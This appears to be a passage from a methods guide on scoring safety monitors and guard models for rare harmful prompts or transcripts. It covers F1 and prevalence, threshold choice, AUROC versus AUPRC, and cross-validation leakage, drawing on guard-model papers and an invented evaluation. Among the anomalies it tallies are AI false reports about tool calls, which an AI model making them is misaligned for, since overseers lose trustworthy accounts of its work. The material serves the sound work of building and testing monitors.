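*TWGuard*, for example, describes a guard model for Taiwanese users. Its data pool was 7.18% unsafe, but its test set was 20% unsafe. On the test set, its F1 was 0.965, against 0.676 for Llama Guard 3, the model it was adapted from. At a prevalence of 7.18%, the same error rates give F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.59. At 1%, they give 0.88 and 0.27, a gap more than twice as large as on the test set. The 0.88 is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 532 safe prompts, and one more would lower it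 to 0.81.

The same F1 also requires very different false positive rates at different prevalences. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.80. To reach that F1, it can flag 20% of normal cases on a balanced set, but only 0.2% at 1% prevalence. In the invented evaluation, that would be 8 false alarms instead of A's 79.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) studied this effect more generally in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. They calculated four metrics for every combination of true positive rate and true negative rate (the share of normal cases that a detector passes), using prevalences from ten benchmark settings between 0.19% and 90%. For a detector that is right about half the time on both anomalies and normal cases, changing the prevalence alone moved F1 from nearly 0 to about 0.65. The metrics agreed less with one another when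 anomalies were rare, and F1 and AUROC agreed least. These two metrics are therefore most likely to rank detectors differently when anomalies are rare, as they are for safety monitors.

Some of their values come from reading a plot, and at least one looks wrong. For perfect recall, a false positive rate of 40% and a prevalence of 5%, they put F1 at about 0.5, but the formula gives 0.21.

### Setting the threshold

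Guard models that output a probability often flag a case when it reaches 0.5. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, used this threshold for every model they compared, partly because operators often don't know the real prevalence and so can't tune for it. A fixed threshold also has the advantage of not being fitted to the test data. But a model can rank cases well and still have a low F1 because 0.5 is a poor threshold for its scores.

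In tests by Lek and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, had an AUPRC of 0.909 on one dataset but an F1 of only 0.262. F1 must be much higher at some other threshold, because such a high AUPRC would be impossible if F1 were that low at every threshold. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking of two models. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher AUPRC than Lek and colleagues' own guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 (0.689 against 0.776).

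Lipton and colleagues showed that when a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, F1 is highest if the detector flags every case whose score is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. Calibrated means that the scores match the observed frequencies, so 30% of all cases scored 0.3 are anomalies.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of flagged cases and the number of anomalies. Flagging one more case that has probability s of being anomalous adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 if s is greater than half the current F1. If 0.42 were the best F1 that detector A could reach and its scores were calibrated, A should flag any transcript with at least a 21% chance of being anomalous. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximizes F1 is never above 0.5, and it is lower for an imperfect detector.

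Scores don't have to be calibrated for F1 to be high. *Optimizing F-measure* proves that any score that ranks cases by their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 if the evaluator finds the right threshold. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested classifiers on 100,000 artificial cases, about 2% of them positive. The best F1 at a default threshold was 58.0%. Tuning the threshold raised two of the classifiers to 67.5%, the highest F1 possible on that data.

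That experiment had roughly 1,900 positives. With only 40, the search can easily pick a threshold that does well by chance. Suppose ten normal transcripts happen to score just above A's threshold and no anomalies do. Raising the threshold past them would lift A's F1 from 0.42 to 0.45, but the next 4,000 transcripts probably wouldn't have the same anomaly-free range of scores.

Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. They consider a useless detector whose best policy is to flag everything. If its highest-scoring case is an anomaly, flagging only that case can give a higher F1 on the sample than flagging everything. They find that the chance of this mistake starts to shrink only once the sample reaches about (1 − π) / π² cases. At 1% prevalence that is 9,900 cases, more than twice the size of the invented evaluation.

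An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on separate validation data, or within the training folds when using cross-validation, and keep it fixed for the test. The validation data should have the prevalence expected in use. Suppose a detector's best F1 is 0.88 on a balanced set. By the general form of Lipton and colleagues' result, it should flag any score that is at least 0.79 times as common among anomalies as among normal cases. If its best F1 at 1% prevalence is 0.42, the score would have to be about 26 times as common, so a threshold tuned on balanced data would be far too low at that prevalence.

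Equal precision, recall and F1 can indicate that the threshold depended on the test labels. The three are equal when the number of flagged cases equals the number of anomalies, because there are then as many false positives as false negatives. Fourure and colleagues treat this as a reliable sign that someone used the true prevalence to set the threshold, but it can also happen by chance. One version of TWGuard scored 0.962 on all three measures with its ordinary fixed threshold, because it made five false positives and five false negatives.

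Even with a correctly tuned F1 threshold, whether a case is flagged depends on the other cases in the batch. This is odd for a safety monitor, because the harm the case could do doesn't depend on them. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. The F1-optimal rule flags it if every other case in the batch is less likely to be positive, but passes it if all the others have a probability of 50%. A threshold based on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle is usually easier to defend.

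### Macro and weighted F1

So far, F1 has meant the F1 of the anomaly class. An evaluator can also calculate F1 for the normal class by treating normal cases as the positives, and many software packages report an average of the two scores. Macro F1 is the plain average, while weighted F1 weights each class by its number of cases. In the invented evaluation, the normal class gets 99% of the weight in weighted F1.

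Consider a poor detector that catches only 5 of the 40 anomalies and also flags 5 normal transcripts.

| | Poor detector | Detector A | No alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught | 5 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| F1, anomaly class | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0 |
| F1, normal class | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Macro F1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.985 |

The poor detector misses seven out of eight anomalies but has the highest weighted F1. Detector A has the lowest, below even a detector that never raises an alarm. Weighted F1 has the same fault here as accuracy, and a paper that gives an F1 of 0.98 on rare anomalies without naming the class may be reporting weighted F1. Macro F1 puts the three detectors in a sensible order, but the poor detector's 0.60 looks respectable only because the normal class's F1 counts for half of the average.

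Evaluators also use macro F1 to average over several kinds of anomaly, but rare kinds can have more influence on this average because their baseline F1 is lower. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, one label applies to half of the cases and another to a tenth. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, for an average of 0.42. Perfect detection of the rare label would raise the average to 0.84, while perfect detection of the common one would raise it only to 0.59.

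They saw this effect when they assigned subject labels to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. With thresholds tuned for macro F1, the system applied "Platypus" and several other very rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. It had no useful information about those terms, so flagging nearly everything gave the best F1. Averaging F1 over thousands of labels hid the problem. A monitor tuned this way for many rare kinds of misbehaviour could flag ordinary traffic for the kinds it is worst at detecting.

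### True negatives, costs and the alternatives

F1 leaves out true negatives, so adding 100,000 easy normal transcripts that A always passes wouldn't change its score. This is often an advantage, because a detector earns no credit for passing cases that nobody would mistake for anomalies. But you can't tell from F1 alone how much normal traffic the false alarms came from.

The way F1 weighs missed anomalies against false alarms is a bigger limitation. If A caught one more anomaly, its F1 would rise by 0.01, about as much as if it raised four fewer false alarms. In general, catching one more anomaly raises F1 about as much as avoiding (2 − F1) / F1 false alarms, which is 3.7 for A. On a balanced set, where A's F1 is 0.88, the ratio would be only 1.3. Neither ratio reflects the consequences of a missed cyberattack or an unnecessary review.

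F-beta lets the evaluator shift the balance with a parameter β:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Setting β to 1 gives F1. With β = 2, each missed anomaly counts four times as much in the denominator as a false alarm, and A scores 0.59. With β = 0.5, each false alarm counts four times as much as a missed anomaly, and A scores 0.33. F-beta still depends on prevalence, and choosing β is only a rough substitute for estimating how much harm each kind of error causes.

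The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts. It is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the true labels:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

MCC is 1 for perfect detection, 0 on average for random flagging and −1 when every decision is wrong. Unlike F1, it has the same average value for random flagging at every prevalence, and swapping the two classes doesn't change it. But a detector's MCC varies with prevalence. With A's error rates, it is 0.79 on a balanced set, 0.47 at 1% prevalence and 0.17 at 0.1%.

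Readers should also check which scale an MCC score uses. Hermary and colleagues convert MCC to a range from 0 to 1, so random flagging scores 0.5 and A would score 0.74. On their most imbalanced dataset, a detector could score about 0.4 while finding no anomalies and passing barely 10% of normal cases. On the usual scale of −1 to 1, the same detector would score about −0.2, which readers are much less likely to mistake for a decent result.

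### Reporting F1 for guard models

Kang and colleagues chose F1, recall and the false positive rate for their 19 guards because many commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return a decision without a score. AUPRC requires scores, so this is a good reason to use F1 when comparing such services with open models. Kang and colleagues also argue that the token probabilities of open guard models may not be calibrated, but this is a weaker reason because AUPRC depends only on how the scores rank the cases.

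Reporting recall alongside F1 makes the results much more useful. On the finance examples, Llama Guard 2 and Bedrock Guardrail have almost the same F1, 0.646 and 0.641, but their recall is 82.8% and 53.0%. If exactly half of the examples are unsafe, Llama Guard 2 flags about 74% of the safe ones and Bedrock Guardrail about 12%. At 1% prevalence, their F1 scores would be 0.02 and 0.08, and Llama Guard 2 would be hardly better than flagging everything.

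Other papers don't report enough to make this calculation. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports only F1 for a guard model aimed at finance, medicine and law. The model scores 93.3% on prompts in the paper's own test set. On a balanced set, a recall of 95% with a false positive rate of 8.6% would give that score, and so would a recall of 88% with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 1% prevalence, the first combination would have an F1 of 0.18 and the second 0.70.

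Choi and colleagues also average F1 over six public sets of prompts. Their model scores 85.7%, and WildGuard, an earlier guard model, scores 84.2%. Unless the six sets have the same share of harmful prompts, that average combines scores with different baselines, and a different mix of sets could erase the 1.5-point lead.

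## Computing AUROC and AUPRC and choosing between them

Unlike F1, AUROC and AUPRC cover every threshold, but they can point to different detectors as the better one when anomalies are rare.

### A ranking of ten transcripts

Suppose a detector ranks ten invented transcripts from most to least suspicious, and three of them are anomalous.

| Rank | Transcript | Normal transcripts ranked below it | Precision down to this rank |
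|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | 7 of 7 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | Normal | | |
| 3 | Anomaly | 6 of 7 | 2 / 3 |
| 4 | Normal | | |
| 5 | Normal | | |
| 6 | Anomaly | 4 of 7 | 3 / 6 |
| 7 to 10 | Normal | | |

Three anomalies and seven normal transcripts make 21 pairs. The detector ranks the anomaly higher in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of them, so AUROC is 17 / 21, or 0.81.

Drawing the curve gives the same answer. As we go down the ranking, each anomaly moves the curve up by 1/3 and each normal transcript moves it right by 1/7. These steps divide the plot into 21 equal rectangles, one for each pair, and the 17 under the curve are the correctly ordered pairs. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, note that this area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, a much older measure of whether one group tends to score higher than another.

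The rule that ties count half matters for judges that answer only yes or no. A judge that makes the same decisions as detector A in the invented evaluation, but gives no scores, orders 124,192 of the 158,400 pairs correctly and 632 wrongly, and ties the other 33,576. Its AUROC is 0.89, while A's is 0.95, although the two make identical errors at that threshold. Comparing a yes-or-no judge with a scored detector by AUROC therefore partly measures how fine-grained their outputs are.

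### Why AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence

Suppose we replace each normal transcript in the list of ten with ten normal transcripts that score about the same. Prevalence drops from 30% to 4%. The anomaly that ranked above 6 of 7 normal transcripts now ranks above 60 of 70, and AUROC is still 0.81. Adding more cases of the same kind makes the measured AUROC less noisy but doesn't shift it.

This is useful when anomalies are scarce. An evaluator can stage 40 anomalies, add every normal transcript available and get an AUROC that should also apply to real traffic, where anomalies may be a hundred times rarer. But AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. A's AUROC is 0.95 at both 1% and 0.1% prevalence, but its precision falls from 29% to 4%. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, objects to AUROC on imbalanced data mainly because it neglects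 precision.

The thresholds an operator could use also contribute very little to the area. The part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate below 1% is a strip 0.01 wide and at most 1 high, so it contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC. A's 0.015 lead over B in the invented evaluation could come entirely from thresholds that flag more than a tenth of normal traffic.

### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.80

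Two more invented detectors, C and D, have the same AUROC even though they rank anomalies very differently. C ranks 60% of the anomalies above every normal case and scatters the rest at random among the normal cases, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. D spreads the anomalies evenly over the range of the top 40% of normal scores. On average, 20% of normal cases score above an anomaly, so D's AUROC is also 0.80.

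| False positive rate | C catches | D catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 28.6% | 71% | 71% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

The invented evaluation has 40 anomalies and 3,960 normal transcripts, so a 1% false positive rate means about 40 false alarms. At that rate, C finds 24 anomalies and D finds one. But if missing a single anomaly were unacceptable and the operator could examine 40% of normal traffic, D would be the better choice, because C would still miss about ten.

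Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a less extreme pair of classifiers, also with AUROCs of 0.8. One had good "early retrieval", meaning that it ranked many positives near the top, and the other had poor early retrieval. The score distributions they used imply that the first catches about 32% of positives at a 1% false positive rate and the second about 4%.

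### Average precision and its baseline

For the list of ten, average precision is the mean of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.72. With ten times as many normal transcripts, the precisions are 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and average precision falls to 0.42. The detector orders the same share of pairs correctly in both cases.

For C and D, precision at any threshold follows from the two error rates and the prevalence π:

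precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Throughout the top 40% of normal scores, D's true positive rate is 2.5 times its false positive rate. At 1% prevalence, its precision is therefore 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.99), or about 2.5%, until it has caught every anomaly, and its AUPRC is 0.025. C has 100% precision for the first 60% of the anomalies, which contributes 0.60 to the area. The remaining 40% add only 0.014 because C flags many normal cases in the process of catching them. Its AUPRC is about 0.61.

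| Prevalence | C's AUPRC | D's AUPRC | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

The last column is the baseline, which is about equal to the prevalence. In small test sets random scores do slightly better than that, because an anomaly sometimes ranks first by chance and gets a precision of 1. Their average AUPRC is 0.012 on the 4,000 invented transcripts and 0.018 on a single fold with 8 anomalies among 800.

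AUPRC can be high even when anomalies are rare, as C's column shows. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a heart condition with 471 negatives for every positive, also notes that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence.

Real detectors are imperfect, though, so their AUPRCs from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested five programs that search for genes for microRNAs (short regulatory molecules) on two datasets, one with 6.9% positive cases and the other with 0.8%. The results for three of the programs are below.

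| Program | AUROC, 6.9% positive | AUPRC, 6.9% positive | AUROC, 0.8% positive | AUPRC, 0.8% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

RNAmicro's AUROC was slightly higher on the second dataset, so its ranking hadn't become much worse, but its AUPRC was ten times lower. The second dataset had far more negatives for each positive, and the negatives were also of a different kind, so the two AUPRCs alone aren't enough to tell how much of the drop was due to the program.

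Dividing each AUPRC by its baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the highest possible ratio differs between datasets. MiRFinder's AUPRC was about 14 times the baseline on the first dataset and 13 times on the second, but the highest possible ratios were 14.5 and 122. The program was therefore nearly perfect on the first dataset and weak on the second, despite the similar ratios. An evaluator who has all the scores can do better by recalculating precision at every threshold with the prevalence expected in use. This requires enough normal cases to measure low false positive rates.

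### Joining the points

Average precision needs no assumptions about what happens between thresholds when every case has a different score. If a detector gives only a few distinct scores, its precision-recall curve has only a few points, and the evaluator has to choose how to join them. Straight lines overstate performance on a precision-recall plot, although they are correct on an ROC plot, where an operator could reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

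Davis and Goadrich explain why with a dataset of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier has 5 true and 5 false positives, for a precision of 0.50. At a lower threshold, it has 10 true and 30 false positives, for a precision of 0.25. Between the two thresholds, each extra true positive comes with five extra false positives. When the classifier has found 7 positives, it has also flagged 15 negatives, so its precision is 7 / 22, or 0.32. A straight line between the two precision-recall points would give 0.40.

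The error is largest when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, a curve built from a single point had an area of 0.031 with the correct method and 0.50 with straight lines.

A yes-or-no judge is such a case. For the judge that copies A's decisions, starting the curve at a precision of 1, as is usual, and drawing straight lines through the single real point gives an AUPRC of 0.55. The correct method gives 0.24, and average precision, with tied cases treated as one group, gives 0.23. Software packages differ in how they handle ties and join points, so a paper that reports AUPRC should name the method. For a judge without scores, reporting precision and recall without AUPRC is simpler.

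### The dispute over imbalanced data

The many papers that call AUPRC the better metric when positives are rare usually cite Davis and Goadrich or Saito and Rehmsmeier, although neither of those sources makes quite that claim.

Davis and Goadrich recommended precision-recall curves for highly skewed data because, when normal cases are plentiful, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate but clearly changes precision. They didn't recommend AUPRC over AUROC. They also proved that, on a given dataset, one classifier's curve is at or above another's everywhere on the ROC plot if and only if the same is true on the precision-recall plot. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross, as C's and D's do at a false positive rate of 28.6%. In their own example of crossing curves, one curve had the lower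 AUROC (0.813 against 0.875) but the higher AUPRC (0.514 against 0.038). They concluded that an algorithm which optimises one area won't necessarily optimise the other.

Saito and Rehmsmeier were mainly concerned with how people read the plots. With 1,000 cases of each class, one point on their simulated ROC curves represents 500 true positives and 160 false positives. With 10,000 negatives, the same point represents 1,600 false positives, and precision falls from 76% to 24%, but the ROC plot looks identical. They concluded that the precision-recall plot is the most informative for imbalanced data. They also went further than Davis and Goadrich, calling AUROC inadequate for judging early retrieval and AUPRC effective for comparing classifiers. But they limited their analysis to evaluating a finished model, ideally on data with the same class proportions as the real population.

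McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They searched over 1.5 million papers, using language models for part of the screening, and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, still makes it, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, and adds that the abundant normal samples may dominate AUROC. AUROC doesn't work that way, because every pair it compares contains exactly one anomaly and one normal case.

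Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the anomalies. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen anomaly, FPR(t) the share of normal cases that score above t, and F(t) the share of all cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π)·E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

where E is the average over anomalies. For AUROC, the evaluator sets the threshold at each anomaly in turn, notes the false positive rate and takes the plain average. In the list of ten, the rates are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, which average 4/21, and 1 − 4/21 is the 17/21 found by counting pairs. For AUPRC, the evaluator first divides each rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. False positives near the top of the ranking therefore count for more, because the detector has flagged few cases by that point.

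The second theorem is about fixing a single mistake, meaning a normal case ranked immediately above an anomaly. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but according to the theorem it raises AUPRC more the closer the pair is to the top. The list of ten contains two such mistakes, and fixing either raises AUROC from 17/21 to 18/21. Fixing the one at ranks 2 and 3 raises average precision by 0.11, while fixing the one at ranks 5 and 6 raises it by only 0.03.

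As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. Moving an anomaly up from rank k to rank k − 1 raises its precision by the old precision divided by k − 1. That gain usually shrinks further down the list, but it can grow if precision rises. Take a ranking with four normal cases, three anomalies, one normal case and a last anomaly. Swapping the last anomaly with the normal case just above it adds 0.0139 to average precision, while swapping the first anomaly with the normal case just above it adds only 0.0125. The proof fails here because it leaves out the swap's effect on the number of cases flagged. With rare anomalies and a reasonable detector, precision mostly falls down the ranking, so swaps nearer the top still generally add more.

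McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation supports this, because the classifier with good early retrieval had the higher AUPRC on both balanced and imbalanced data. Similarly, C still has a higher AUPRC than D on a balanced set (0.86 against 0.71).

Imbalance still matters, because F(t) depends on prevalence. Suppose a strict threshold catches 50% of anomalies and flags 0.1% of normal cases, while a loose one catches 90% and flags 20%. By the theorem, AUPRC weights the false positive rate at the strict threshold 2.2 times as heavily as at the loose one on balanced data, and 35 times as heavily at 1% prevalence. Rarity also limits which thresholds an operator can practically use. People who prefer AUPRC for rare positives often have a good practical reason, which is the work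 of reviewing alarms rather than a defect in AUROC.

### Choosing a metric for a monitor

AUPRC is more relevant than AUROC if reviewers will read only the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues recommend it when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. Similarly, a team that can read only 50 transcripts a day would find C far more useful than D. The true positive rate at a false positive rate low enough for the team to read every flagged transcript measures this usefulness more directly than either area.

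Where missed positives do the most harm, as in early cancer screening, they recommend AUROC. They reason that the operator will set a low threshold, so fixing mistakes near the top of the ranking wouldn't change which cases the detector misses. This makes sense for screening, and also for a first-stage monitor that sends a large share of traffic to a slower, more accurate one. At a threshold that sends on 40% of normal traffic, D would send on every anomaly and C only three quarters of them. AUROC doesn't reflect even this difference, since it is the same for C and D.

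The advice works poorly for a monitor when people review every alarm. A missed cyberattack may be extremely harmful, but reviewers still can't read 40% of normal traffic, so the operator has to use a high threshold. The important measure is then how many anomalies the detector catches within the reviewers' capacity.

McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, because it treats all mistakes equally. Equal treatment is an odd assumption for safety monitors, because it makes the difference between false positive rates of 50% and 51% as important as the difference between 0% and 1%. McDermott and colleagues don't object to reporting both metrics, and *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* does so, using average precision to select models and AUROC as a summary that doesn't depend on the base rate. An evaluator who reports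 both should state the prevalence next to the AUPRC.

The third theorem of McDermott and colleagues concerns two groups with different prevalences, such as coding tasks and ordinary chats. Suppose the detector's scores are calibrated probabilities in the group where anomalies are rarer. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the mistake that would raise AUPRC the most if corrected will almost certainly lie entirely within the other group. Developers who tune a detector for AUPRC may therefore improve it mainly where anomalies are already more common.

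The proof relies on the second theorem, so it has the same gap, but one of their simulations doesn't depend on that theorem. They took one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, repeatedly shuffled nearby scores at random, and kept whichever shuffle gave the best overall result. Selecting by AUROC improved ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC made it worse in the group with fewer positives. With only 100 cases per group, that group had about one positive in each of the 20 simulated datasets, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias towards the group with more positives was clearer where the prevalences differed more.

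AUROC and average precision can also favour improvements on different types of anomaly. Suppose the 40 invented anomalies are 30 leaked passwords, mostly ranked near the top, and 10 false reports about tool calls, mostly ranked much lower. One change to the detector moves a leak, the 25th anomaly in the ranking, from rank 60 to rank 30. Another moves a false report, the 36th anomaly, from rank 1,000 to rank 500. The change to the leak raises average precision by 0.010 and AUROC by 0.0002, while the change to the false report raises average precision by 0.001 and AUROC by 0.003.

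A high overall AUROC can still hide poor detection of one type of anomaly, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the number of anomalies. Detector A's 0.95 could be 0.99 on leaked passwords and 0.83 on false reports. The evaluator should calculate AUROC separately for each type, comparing its anomalies with all the normal transcripts. AUPRC is harder to compare across types because the baselines differ: 0.0075 for the 30 leaks and 0.0025 for the 10 false reports.

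## Running cross-validation and combining the folds

All of these metrics need scores for cases that the detector did not train on, which cross-validation provides. The evaluator works in this order:

1. Group related cases, such as paraphrases of one prompt.
2. Assign whole groups to folds, giving each fold its share of the anomalies.
3. Hold out one fold, and use only the others to choose the layer, features and threshold and to train the detector.
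4. Score the held-out fold, and save each case's score, fold number and whether it raised an alarm.
5. Repeat for every fold, then combine the results.

Mistakes in the first three steps mostly make a detector look better than it is, while mistakes in the last step can raise or lower its scores.

### Assigning cases to folds

Stratified cross-validation divides the anomalies as evenly as possible among the folds. If the evaluator assigned the 40 invented anomalies to ten folds at random, at least one fold would have none about 14% of the time, and recall and AUROC are undefined for a fold without anomalies. With five folds, this would be very unlikely, but random assignment could still leave a fold without any anomalies of a particular kind. If 10 of the 40 are false reports about tool calls, at least one of the five folds would have none of them about 48% of the time. Stratifying by kind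 puts two false reports and six other anomalies in each fold.

Grouping related examples in the same fold prevents a detector from training on near-copies of its test cases. If a red team wrote one prompt and paraphrased it five times, all six versions belong in one fold. The same applies to transcripts built from the same template and to repeated attempts at the same task.

Datasets can also act as groups, because each has its own style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Separate test data gave an AUROC of 0.997 and so did not reveal the problem, because it came from the same sources as the training data.

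One likely reason is that most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict the label from features that identified the dataset. A classifier trained on the same activations to identify the dataset was right 89.1% of the time. This may not be the whole explanation, because accuracy also dropped on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and a related classifier's AUROC barely changed after the removal of 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts. Holding out a dataset also removes useful examples of its attacks from the training data, so some of the drop comes from the difficulty of detecting unfamiliar attacks.

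Grouping and stratification can conflict. Suppose 20 of the 40 invented anomalies came from one template. Keeping them together would leave one fold with at least 20 anomalies and the other four with about five each. The evaluator should still keep them together, because uneven folds mainly add noise, while splitting these anomalies across folds would inflate the results.

### Choosing the layer, features and threshold

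Suppose the evaluator tries probes on ten layers, and each would catch 80% of anomalies in the long run. On 40 anomalies, each probe catches 32 on average, give or take two or three. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would catch about 36. Reporting that probe's result would give a recall of 90%, although all ten probes are equally good. Errors on neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still exceed the three anomalies that separate detectors A and B.

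*Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be in systems that classify very brief, involuntary facial movements. The test used 442 video clips from 68 people and held out one person at a time. The original evaluation of one published system measured F1 on the held-out person after each pass through the training data and kept the best version. This gave a macro F1 of 77.2%, which fell to 49.6% when the number of training passes was the same for every held-out person.

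Each person had only six or seven clips, so some version of the model was likely to do well on them by chance. When Varanka and colleagues chose the stopping point on separate validation data instead, the result was again 49.6%. They also introduced the leak into two other systems, and the scores rose from 71.2% to 77.4% and from 70.3% to 83.8%. The leak had therefore made the first system look about as good as competing systems that were about 20 points better.

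Nested cross-validation avoids this by running a second cross-validation inside each training part. In the invented evaluation, the four remaining folds contain 32 anomalies and 3,168 normal transcripts. The evaluator splits these into four inner folds, tests every candidate layer on them and picks the best. The evaluator then trains a probe on that layer using the whole training part and scores the held-out fold once. Choosing features, normalising activations and setting the threshold should also use only the training part.

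With ten candidate layers, this means training 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 probes, which is practical for logistic regression but probably not for a large guard model. The chosen layer may also differ between the five rounds, especially with so few anomalies to base the choice on. The result then applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and the evaluator would run that procedure on all the data to build the final detector.

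Fixing the settings in advance takes less compute. Fomin used the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B by default, although layer 27 was slightly more accurate on held-out datasets (82.3% against 81.8%). But for the other models, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so those results may be a little too high.

### Oversampling inside the training part

Developers sometimes balance the training data by copying anomalies or generating new ones from them. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of a test anomaly end up in the training part.

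Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, measured how much oversampling before the split inflates AUROC. They used random data, on which the correct AUROC is 0.5. In one simulation, they trained decision trees on 100 cases, 10 of them positive. Copying positives before the split raised the measured AUROC by 0.40, to about 0.9. They also tested SMOTE, which creates artificial cases on the line between a positive and one of its nearest neighbours. Using SMOTE before the split raised AUROC by 0.11 with one new case per positive and by 0.29 with five. When they oversampled only the training part, AUROC was 0.5 throughout.

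The effect was almost as large on some real data. When predicting whether breast cancer would return, applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUROC of 0.91, while the correct procedure gave 0.54. The bias was negligible on very large datasets and on easy tasks. Randomly discarding negatives before the split did not bias AUROC, because it creates no copies. The faulty procedure therefore made oversampling look much better than discarding negatives, but the two performed similarly when Blagus and Lusa tested them correctly.

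Paraphrasing the known anomalies with a language model carries the same risk. The evaluator can add paraphrases of the 32 training anomalies in each round, but the test fold should contain only its 8 original anomalies and 792 normal transcripts. Even without leakage, balancing the test fold would inflate F1 by raising the prevalence of anomalies.

### Detectors that train only on normal cases

For an outlier model, only the normal transcripts need to rotate between fitting and scoring. In each of five rounds, the evaluator fits the model to 3,168 normal transcripts and scores the other 792 and all 40 anomalies. Each normal transcript gets one score, and each anomaly gets five, from five slightly different models.

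This makes much better use of the anomalies. Each round compares all 40 anomalies with 792 normal transcripts, so the five rounds together cover all 158,400 possible pairs. Both scores in every pair come from the same model. A probe that trains on anomalies can be tested on only 8 of them in each round, so its five rounds cover 31,680 pairs.

Fourure and colleagues recommend testing on all the anomalies for this reason. On their medical dataset, doing so cut the standard deviation of AUROC over 100 random splits from 0.065 to 0.020. Part of that improvement is misleading because every split used the same anomalies, so the smaller figure leaves out the uncertainty about whether other anomalies would be equally easy to detect. Similarly, scoring 40 anomalies five times still gives a sample of 40 anomalies, not 200.

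F1 needs an adjustment under this scheme because each round has 40 anomalies among 832 transcripts, a prevalence of 4.8% instead of the original 1%. At A's error rates, F1 would be 0.73 in a typical round, compared with 0.42 at the original prevalence. The evaluator should average the true and false positive rates over the rounds and calculate F1 from them at the intended prevalence.

The scheme also depends on making every choice without the anomalies. An evaluator who chooses among ten layers by how well each detects the 40 anomalies has in effect trained on them, and needs nested folds again. The threshold is easier to set without anomalies, because the evaluator can choose it to flag a given share of normal cases, using cases from the training part that the model was not fitted to.

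### Holding out a whole kind of anomaly

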